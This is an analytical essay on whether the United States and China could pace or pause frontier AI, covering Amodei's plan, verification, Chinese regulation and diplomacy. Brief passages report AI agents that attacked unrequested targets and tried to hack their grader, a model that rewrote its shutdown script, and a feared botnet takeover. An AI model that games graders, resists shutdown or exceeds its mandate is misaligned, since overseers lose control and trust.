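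If the United States lost the lead by accident, it could speed up again as long as it still had the compute. If a Chinese lab got three months ahead, an American lab working 1.9 times as fast would gain 0.9 months on it every month and catch up in a little over three months. However, Parrack's 1.9 applies to labs with equally capable models, and better models can do better AI research. If a Chinese lab were ahead when AI took over most of the research, it might pull away despite having less compute. Losing the lead looks recoverable today, but it would be far more dangerous close to full automation, when supporters of pacing most want to slow down.

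### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026 Amodei thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable. In September he called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the OpenAI breach, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

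He also thought that extra time had become more useful. Safety researchers can learn a great deal from current models, but they would have learnt little from the models of 2023, when people proposed a pause, because those were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

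His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
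2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, and by November the evaluators had started work. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called this the first time a lab had promised unilateral measures, but thought them modest. That seems fair, because although embedded evaluators would let outsiders verify a slowdown, Anthropic could admit them and keep training as fast as before.

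Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls on chips while it seeks cooperation with China. Anthropic asks for more in a policy paper about the state of AI in 2028, including tighter controls and action against distillation. It also wants to stop Chinese labs from getting American compute through smuggling and foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

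Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind make a slowdown more urgent but not more feasible, because neither gives grounds for thinking that foreign companies would fail to take up the work. To prevent that, he still relies on chip controls. In January he proposed to "spend" the time they would gain, and he now wants to use more of it. He does not say that one country is enough, since his third step is global. But nearly all the frontier companies in democratic countries are American, so the US government could carry out most of the second step by itself.

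One of the plan's critics, Karpf (2026), agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of a man whose company is ahead and about to go public. Slowing every company would benefit the one in the lead, which is a good reason for a government, rather than the industry, to set the limit.

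In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. If the danger is smaller than Amodei supposes, the United States can give up more of its lead for safety than Amodei would allow.

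### What the leader would need

For the leading country to slow AI by itself, its compute lead has to last at least as long as the slowdown, which isn't guaranteed. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see only a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. New chips also arrive so fast that those exported during a few years of lax controls could exceed all the compute the country has now.

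Its labs also have to keep their weights and methods secret. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight through distillation or theft and, citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, says the labs are not on track to keep out a foreign state. Pacing would give them time to improve their security. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats theft as less of a threat. In its scenario, China steals both weights and algorithmic secrets but still stays 3–6 months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. But a leader recovers from a theft by moving faster than the thief, which is harder if it has chosen to go slowly.

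Better security would also weaken the argument from dependence. A Chinese lab that could no longer copy American models would progress more slowly, but its speed would no longer depend much on how fast American labs move. Slowing the American labs further would then do little to slow China, except by giving Chinese researchers fewer proven ideas to pursue.

Finally, the followers must be unable to take the lead themselves. The techniques that Chinese labs have already invented suggest that a lack of ideas would not hold them back forever, so the main constraint would have to be a shortage of chips. China would have a strong motive to overcome that shortage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and it would hardly be more willing to accept that place without a deal. A slowdown of about a year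 is therefore much more plausible than an indefinite one, because China would have less time to get the chips.

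## The case that the United States and China must slow AI together

A slowdown that outlasts the American lead would need China's help. In the earlier example, suppose that China does 20 of the 25 units of AI development outside the United States, and everyone else does 5. If the United States alone cuts its 75 units by 40%, developers elsewhere can make up the loss by growing from 25 units to 55, a little more than double. If China also cuts its development by 40%, the remaining countries would have to grow from 5 units to 43, almost ninefold.

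### What pause advocates ask for

Prominent advocates of an AI pause want countries to stop together, though opponents often argue as if America would stop while China carried on. Scott Alexander makes fun of this misreading in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an agreement with China and the other keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be a disaster. He also quotes real advocates. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the area, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pause, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the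 United States and China do, then the rest of the world.

Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, which seems right about countries. Irving did argue for stopping alone, but he was talking about a lab. In August, Sanders came closer to calling for one country to pause alone when he demanded a pause from three American companies.

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change his mind. His objection applies to a unilateral pause and hardly at all to what Yudkowsky and Krueger propose.

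### How a conditional commitment works

A country that pauses alone accepts the disadvantages at once, whatever other countries do. It could instead make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop if something else happens first, and give up almost nothing until that condition is met.

If each government promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. They avoid this deadlock if each promises to stop on a given date, provided the other has made the same promise by then. Yudkowsky's condition is of the second kind, because governments can declare their willingness to stop before they give anything up. In the two-country game, such a promise protects each side from its worst outcome, which is holding back while the other races.

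Alexander describes how the two governments could prepare for a pause. They would first build the monitoring system, then agree on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. During the pause, they would halt the training of new models but allow inference (running existing models). People could keep using chatbots, so a pause would cost the economy much less than many opponents assume.

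A government can abuse a conditional offer to pause by setting a condition it never expects to be met. If Bessent offered to pause as soon as China did, while sure that China wouldn't, he would get credit for restraint without expecting to have to pause.

Cheating is the other worry, and the damage depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead when both countries stop, but Chinese labs secretly continue at full speed. The United States would still have a three-month lead if it found out after three months, but none if it found out after six. China has no lead to absorb such a loss, and three months of secret American work would put it nine months behind. China therefore has more reason to worry about being deceived, though it may also have the stronger incentive to pause, as Alexander argues, because it is losing the race.

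### What each side would have to verify

Alexander thinks the two countries could monitor each other's data centres less intrusively than nuclear powers have monitored each other's weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data, though the comparison with AI is incomplete.

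Satellites can find a large data centre, and inspectors could compare its declared chips with its electricity use. Neither method would show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to tell training from inference, which is difficult with reinforcement learning because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for a customer. A slowdown would be harder to verify than a pause, because any large training run would break a pause, while inspectors checking a slowdown would have to decide whether the run was too large or came too soon.

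The Americans would want to know which chips Chinese companies had smuggled in or rented abroad, and whether the Chinese government was pooling chips in a single lab. The Chinese would have more to inspect, since the United States has roughly nine times as much compute and the strongest American models are kept inside the companies. Each side would also have to check that the other's armed forces weren't doing the banned training, and military sites are the ones governments least like to open to inspectors.

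Chinese officials would also need to see how the US government controls American AI companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has created a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. Chinese officials can't check whether American companies are following rules that the US government won't publish.

### Beijing's reaction to the September essay

Amodei's essay of 12 September was easy for China to criticize, because he called for both China's cooperation and chip controls against it. He predicted that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

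*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who rejected the essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, said that a company gains influence and a higher valuation when people see its product as deciding the future of civilisation.

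The government's own reaction is less clear. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony in AI. But the Global Times article that Stan cites describes a statement from a few days before the essay, in which the ministry rejected American accusations about distillation. The ministry may therefore have been responding to those accusations rather than to the essay. The foreign ministry did object directly to the American companies' calls for a slowdown when it warned about "fear-mongering".

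Xiang's objection is hard to answer. Amodei was in effect asking China to accept being slowed by force now, and then to agree to slow down later, when it would be further behind. The commercial objection is also reasonable, though it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real. Xiao doesn't seem to doubt the danger, having called in April 2025 for the two countries to build trust and "address the existential risks of AI".

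Shortly before the essay, Chinese state media had suggested terms that Beijing might accept. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said any talks must distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also said the United States must first open its own companies to third-party audits and prove that its rules bind them. The Center for American Progress considers this second condition mostly met, partly because an Illinois law requires independent audits. That seems generous, since those audits don't begin until 2028 and the federal rules are secret.

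### Would China agree to slow down?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, collected the more hopeful evidence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang described reckless competition between countries as a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who helps lead China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. President Xi has since asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", at the 2026 launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

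However, none of these officials offered to pause anything. Only one person in MIRI's collection signed a call for a pause, and that person is a scientist without the authority to order one. The officials mostly wanted international rules, often under the United Nations, and the Trump administration rejects that approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

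In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia accepts that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue but rates its willingness to make and keep robust commitments as low. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting them out. This mixed verdict fits the evidence better than MIRI's optimism or a flat dismissal, because Chinese leaders have given good reason to think they would talk about the danger but much less reason to think they would accept a slower pace.

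The Soviet Union's experience is another reason for Chinese caution. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Throttling as a bargaining chip

Simon Goldstein and Salib think the United States will have to pressure China. They expect China to refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be prepared to threaten to restrict China's access to what it needs to develop AI, most obviously chips, and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing.

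Beijing would compare any deal with its prospects if it kept racing. If racing gives it some chance of coming first, a deal that keeps it behind the United States looks worse than racing. Throttling China would reduce that chance without improving the deal. The United States would therefore also have to offer terms that let China improve its position, and American officials who talk about staying ahead would find it hard to win support for those terms.

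The threat of chip restrictions is useful only if China can avoid them by agreeing to slow down. In the autumn of 2026, Washington was restricting chips without asking for a slowdown in return. It left its chip controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. If Beijing expects these restrictions whatever it does, it has no reason to slow its labs to escape them.

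Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, and predicts a policy in between. Goldstein and Salib's plan requires a government willing to use the controls in bargaining. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, instead wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side uses existential risks as bargaining chips. Her approach is probably better for exchanging warnings, which requires little sacrifice. But it gives China much less reason to accept the far greater sacrifice of a slowdown.

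The threat may also become less effective over time. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they are allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind.

### What the talks of 2026 produced

The talks have been much more modest. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

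The Center for American Progress hoped that the September talks would produce five results:

1. a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
2. a shared definition of a genuine security threat
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on controlling AI
5. a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI

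On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (2026), a report of the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it "artificial intelligence".

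The United States and China have agreed, at least on paper, to the incident channel the think tank wanted, and to a dialogue that has a date but no stated mandate to discuss the pace of AI development. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not specify what counts as an incident, so the think tank did not get the definition it wanted. The governments also issued separate statements instead of a joint one. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating.

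In November Bessent said the next round would also include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

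After the summit, Bessent stressed an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent insists that the new agreement has nothing to do with competition and that American labs must keep their lead. The two governments can evidently agree about AI when neither has to develop it more slowly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

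### Slowing down separately

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

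He thought a slowdown without a joint pause was more realistic. Advanced democracies would introduce their own controls, including security and export measures that constrain China. China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Each side would act for its own reasons, so neither would have to trust or inspect the other.

This avoids the hardest parts of a treaty, but it depends on a guess about the party's interests. The Center for American Progress also thinks the party could fear a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country. However, it suspects that the party worries most about an American lab rushing out a model under competitive pressure, and that the party believes its own labs are under control. If so, Beijing has a strong interest in slowing American companies and a much weaker one in slowing Chinese companies. Export controls would further weaken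 its interest in slowing Chinese companies by putting them further behind.

Companies can also take small steps on their own. A few days before Amodei's post, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. A company loses little by waiting two weeks, even if its rivals don't, and it can drop the rule whenever it likes.

With or without a treaty, each government would have to restrain its own labs. Krueger says he focuses on the United States because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. If he is right, restraining the labs may be harder in the United States, where the president has called the danger a hoax and the companies' safety accord is voluntary.

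## China's state-directed approach to AI

The argument that an open economy cannot halt AI starts from competition between companies and the free movement of capital. In China the Communist Party can interfere with both. It can shut down a profitable business, direct public money to the industries it prefers and keep people from leaving the country. A state with these powers might be able to slow AI where a market economy could not. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes a school of "realists" in Washington who worry that central control instead helps China to mobilise its industry and speed AI up.

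State control could make a slowdown in China more effective. The government could get its companies to give up more development, and it could keep their staff and money from moving abroad, where the work could continue. But it cannot control a company in California that expands for its own reasons.

### What Beijing can require

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began as an internet censor. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans.

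| Instrument | Who issues it | What a company must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and security review of generative AI services (2023) | The CAC and six other agencies | Register the service and pass a security assessment | Regulators can warn it, order changes or suspend the service |
| Labels on AI-generated content (2025) | The CAC, with other agencies | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Regulators apply penalties from existing laws |
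| National plans (2017, AI+, the current five-year plan) | The State Council; the legislature approves five-year plans | Nothing directly | It may miss out on subsidies and contracts |
| Public funding | Central and local government funds | Build what the fund wants | It has to find private money |
| Pressure over chips and staff | Regulators and provincial officials, often informally | Buy fewer American chips and keep key staff in the country | Unclear, because there is often no published rule |

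The registration rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a lab can train a model without registering it. The rules let the government stop a product before launch, which restricts deployment but affects development only by cutting off income. Regulators have approved a growing number of services. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. CAC teams mainly check that a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.

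The labelling requirement first appeared in a 2021 regulation that officials barely enforced. They made it more precise in several rounds, and it took full effect four years later, in the autumn of 2025. Revising rules gradually is a sensible way to regulate a new technology, but it is probably too slow for one whose capabilities change within months.

The plans are meant to speed AI up and spread it. The 2017 plan aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030, and Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% to 48% in 2017. Singer and Sheehan call AI+ a "policy meme" because its early form signalled the leadership's priorities to officials without assigning tasks to ministries. Public money follows the same priorities. Government venture capital funds invest in inland regions that private investors avoid, and when private funding for AI start-ups fell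 by almost half in early 2025, state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in new projects. Beijing could cut off this money, but that would do little to stop a lab with a rich private owner. The government would have more control if it allocated the country's chips itself, which it has not done.

Informal pressure is harder to document. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese buyers could infer that the government disapproved of buying it. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leadership, and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some of those staff have reportedly handed in their passports because they know information that could count as state secrets. These restrictions are meant to protect Chinese technology, but if Beijing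 ever slowed its labs, they would also keep researchers from continuing their work elsewhere. No American government could easily copy them.

### The crackdown of 2020–22

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into loose and strict periods. The government imposed few rules until early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and loosened control after ChatGPT appeared. In their account, the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and relaxes it when China seems to be falling behind.

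During the crackdown, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's public offering at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed its shares in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, then worth tens of billions of dollars.

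Beijing will evidently accept heavy losses to bring an industry under control. But the crackdown is weaker evidence about its approach to AI, because the party was targeting monopolies, private wealth and the flow of information. The AI rules of the period dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and regulators did not tell any lab to train smaller models. The rules made platforms let users turn off personalised recommendations, but some provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

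The economic damage from the crackdown is also hard to measure. China's economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. But the country also had strict Covid lockdowns and a property crisis, so these figures don't isolate the crackdown's effect. Singer and Sheehan don't try to separate the causes.

ChatGPT came as a shock because many in the Chinese Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. Chinese companies dominated the market for facial recognition, which the state was buying for surveillance. Years of planning and investment had produced that lead, but American companies were moving ahead in language models. A state has to know where an industry is going in order to steer it, and in 2022 the Chinese government did not know that AI was moving toward language models.

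China then quickly changed course. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected in public and Baidu lobbied in private. The final rules, published three months later, were much milder. The leadership also gave the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, a bigger role in AI policy. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," the title of an article by a leading Chinese AI scholar, summed up the mood.

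Companies can therefore push back in China too, at least when the government fears falling behind. The episode also suggests that Chinese restraint might not last. An American law is hard to pass but also hard to repeal, so a rival government has some reason to rely on it. The Chinese government can stop an industry more easily and can let it resume just as easily.

The evidence for the theory that China alternates between loose and strict periods is thin, because it includes only one strict period. If the theory is right, export controls that put China further behind would create a problem for American strategy by making Beijing less willing to restrain its own labs. The party would be most willing to slow down after catching up, when Americans would be most afraid of losing their lead. Since early 2025 the theory has given no clear prediction, because Chinese AI has looked strong while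 the economy has looked weak.

### Provinces, private labs and published weights

Provinces also distort central plans when they carry them out. Their officials compete to show that they are following the leadership's wishes, so when Beijing signals that it wants AI developed, provinces all start much the same projects. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation report, quotes the party secretary of Guangxi, a minor region for AI, as saying that it "cannot be absent" from the field. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that such duplication could lead to overcapacity and bad debts. In July 2025 Xi himself asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

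The duplication is wasteful and may slow frontier AI development in China by spreading money and chips over too many projects, but Beijing did not choose this effect and cannot adjust it. Local governments might also protect their own companies from a national limit, since they have staked money and careers on them. Wu finds that industry in both countries exploits differences between local and national authorities, although the states lead on AI regulation in the United States, while China's central government keeps more control.

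Provinces build unnecessary data centres because they are rewarded for it. This duplication is good evidence that the party struggles to direct AI efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't stop a large training run, because banning something is easier than planning it well. If Beijing banned training runs above a certain size, it would have to watch only the companies with enough chips for them, and it already knows which companies those are.

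The leading labs are mostly private, and some are pursuing goals that the national plans don't mention. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and drew little public attention until its models began to rival American ones. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came across as devoted to building AGI. Fu notes that Chinese companies kept releasing new language models even though national strategy favoured practical applications. The state has tolerated this so far, so it is hard to tell how much control it would have if it objected.

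Published weights are a firmer limit, because once people abroad have downloaded a model, the Chinese government can't get it back or stop anyone from running it. Beijing can act only before publication, and it has been considering doing so. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had made protecting Chinese ones seem more urgent. Limiting foreigners' access to open-weight models would in effect require limiting everyone's, because anyone in China who can download the weights can send them abroad.

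Nine days after that report, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source", which some took to settle the matter. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the same speech also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

On 3 December DeepSeek published its own policy, which requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. The first comparison is reasonable, since publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. But if every lab used this test, one careless release would loosen the standard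 for all of them. About a week before the policy was published, the outside evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, and those safeguards protect only people who use the hosted version.

### Slowing AI to protect jobs

The Chinese government has come closest to a deliberate slowdown in its policy on jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes two surveys of people who advise the government and companies on AI. Asked in early 2024 to rank seven risks, they put the effect on employment sixth. In early 2026 they put it second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan stresses that only about a dozen people took part, but official documents also showed growing concern about employment.

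Sheehan traces some of the change to Wuhan, where Baidu began to roll out driverless taxis in 2024. A local taxi company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the phrase spread across Chinese social media. Several well-placed people separately told Sheehan that the episode had changed official thinking. He also reports a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who later met Bessent for the AI talks, had become worried about jobs and commissioned a study.

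The AI+ plan calls for assessments of the risk to employment, and a later, non-mandatory national standard explains how to do them. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to address AI's effect on jobs. In October the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including a system to monitor job losses and warn of them early, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The guidelines call for using AI first in industries that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, they call for carefully managing the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*.

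This policy paces the deployment of AI but leaves labs free to build more capable models. It could even help them if chips that would have served customers became available for research. It also conflicts with the government's other targets, since China expects AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% penetration by 2030.

Chinese courts have made it somewhat harder for companies to replace workers with AI. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case of Zhou, a worker who checked the output of AI models for a technology company. When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower post and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, about a year's salary. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger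 or relocation. The court held that replacing someone with AI was not such a change and that the pay cut made the alternative job unreasonable, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). An arbitration panel in Beijing had already used the same reasoning, treating AI adoption as a business decision whose risks belong to the company.

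These rulings make it more expensive to replace people, though perhaps not expensive enough to stop companies from doing it. In a similar case in Guangzhou, the court ordered a company to pay a dismissed designer 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid. A company that expects to save his salary every year can afford that. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, as saying that the Chinese state lacks the capacity, or the interest, to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow the transition and gain time. That seems right, and it's a much more modest aim than stopping automation.

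### Whether Beijing wants to slow AI itself

Any power Beijing has to slow AI matters only if it wants to use it. The foreign ministry's spokesman answered the American calls for a slower pace in September by asking for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue that Beijing was reacting mostly to how Amodei wrote about China. They write that when a policy proposal comes with an attack on the party, the party will respond to the attack. They found that much of the wider policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, and that some influential members privately expressed an interest in pacing. These private conversations are weak evidence of what Xi would do, but they suggest that the subject is open.

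In mid-November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The article did not call for slowing down. Two weeks later Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that rules should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

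The labs have little reason to ask for restraint. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the labs see themselves as fast followers, expecting American companies to solve the hard problems of safety and security and planning to borrow the solutions. This plan would work poorly if the American companies had not yet solved those problems.

The American government has less direct power over its companies than China's does, and its president is at least as unwilling to use it. Trump said in September that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). The United States has a public campaign for a slower pace. In China, a few leaders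 could decide on a slowdown without one, and outsiders might learn of it only afterwards.

### If China slowed down alone

Suppose again that China does 20 of the world's 100 units of AI development. If it stopped and nobody else changed course, the world would still do 80. Developers elsewhere could replace the loss by growing 25%, far less than they would need to replace the United States. Progress at the frontier would slow even less than total development, because the strongest models are American. *America First* makes the stronger claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model. American labs use some Chinese techniques, so they would lose a source of ideas, but probably not an essential one.

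A Chinese halt could have a larger effect if it changed American policy. Bessent's stated reason for not pausing is that the Chinese won't. If China stopped and could prove it, and American labs then cut their 75 units by a tenth, the world total would fall by 27.5 units instead of 20, and L would be about −0.38. But Trump wants to stay ahead "by a lot", so he might not slow American labs even if China stopped.

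China could also try to slow other countries by force. *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks how long AI would be delayed if China seized Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. One commenter thinks a determined enough party leadership could stop AI for good. Another says "definitely not", and notes that the United States could not even keep the Taliban out of power in Afghanistan. Neither estimates how long the loss of Taiwan's factories would delay AI. The delay might be long, but seizing Taiwan would be an act of war, which has its own dangers and has little to do with how a state regulates its economy.

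China has much more influence over when capabilities become widely available, because its companies publish the best open-weight models. If Beijing forbade them to publish anything stronger, criminals and small developers would have to wait until a developer in another country published an equivalent, even if Chinese labs kept training at full speed. China acting alone might delay wide availability more than the United States could, since American labs already keep their strongest models closed. Bessent has been urging American companies to release more open models, which could shorten the wait.

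## How fast AI capabilities cross borders

The effect of a slowdown in one country depends on how quickly developers elsewhere can reach the same capabilities. They might read published research, download open weights, distil leading developers' models, steal their weights or methods, or hire their researchers. They could also make the same discoveries themselves, which gets easier as training gets cheaper. A government can greatly restrict some of these routes but can do little about others.

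### What a government can block

Anyone can learn methods from published research papers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that American companies now share fewer of their cutting-edge findings, while Chinese labs release detailed technical reports with their models. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) adds that American researchers recognise some of this Chinese work as genuine innovation. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that researchers in China now produce more than 40% of the world's AI papers. An American ban on publication would therefore keep less research from spreading than it once would have, and it would also cut off American universities.

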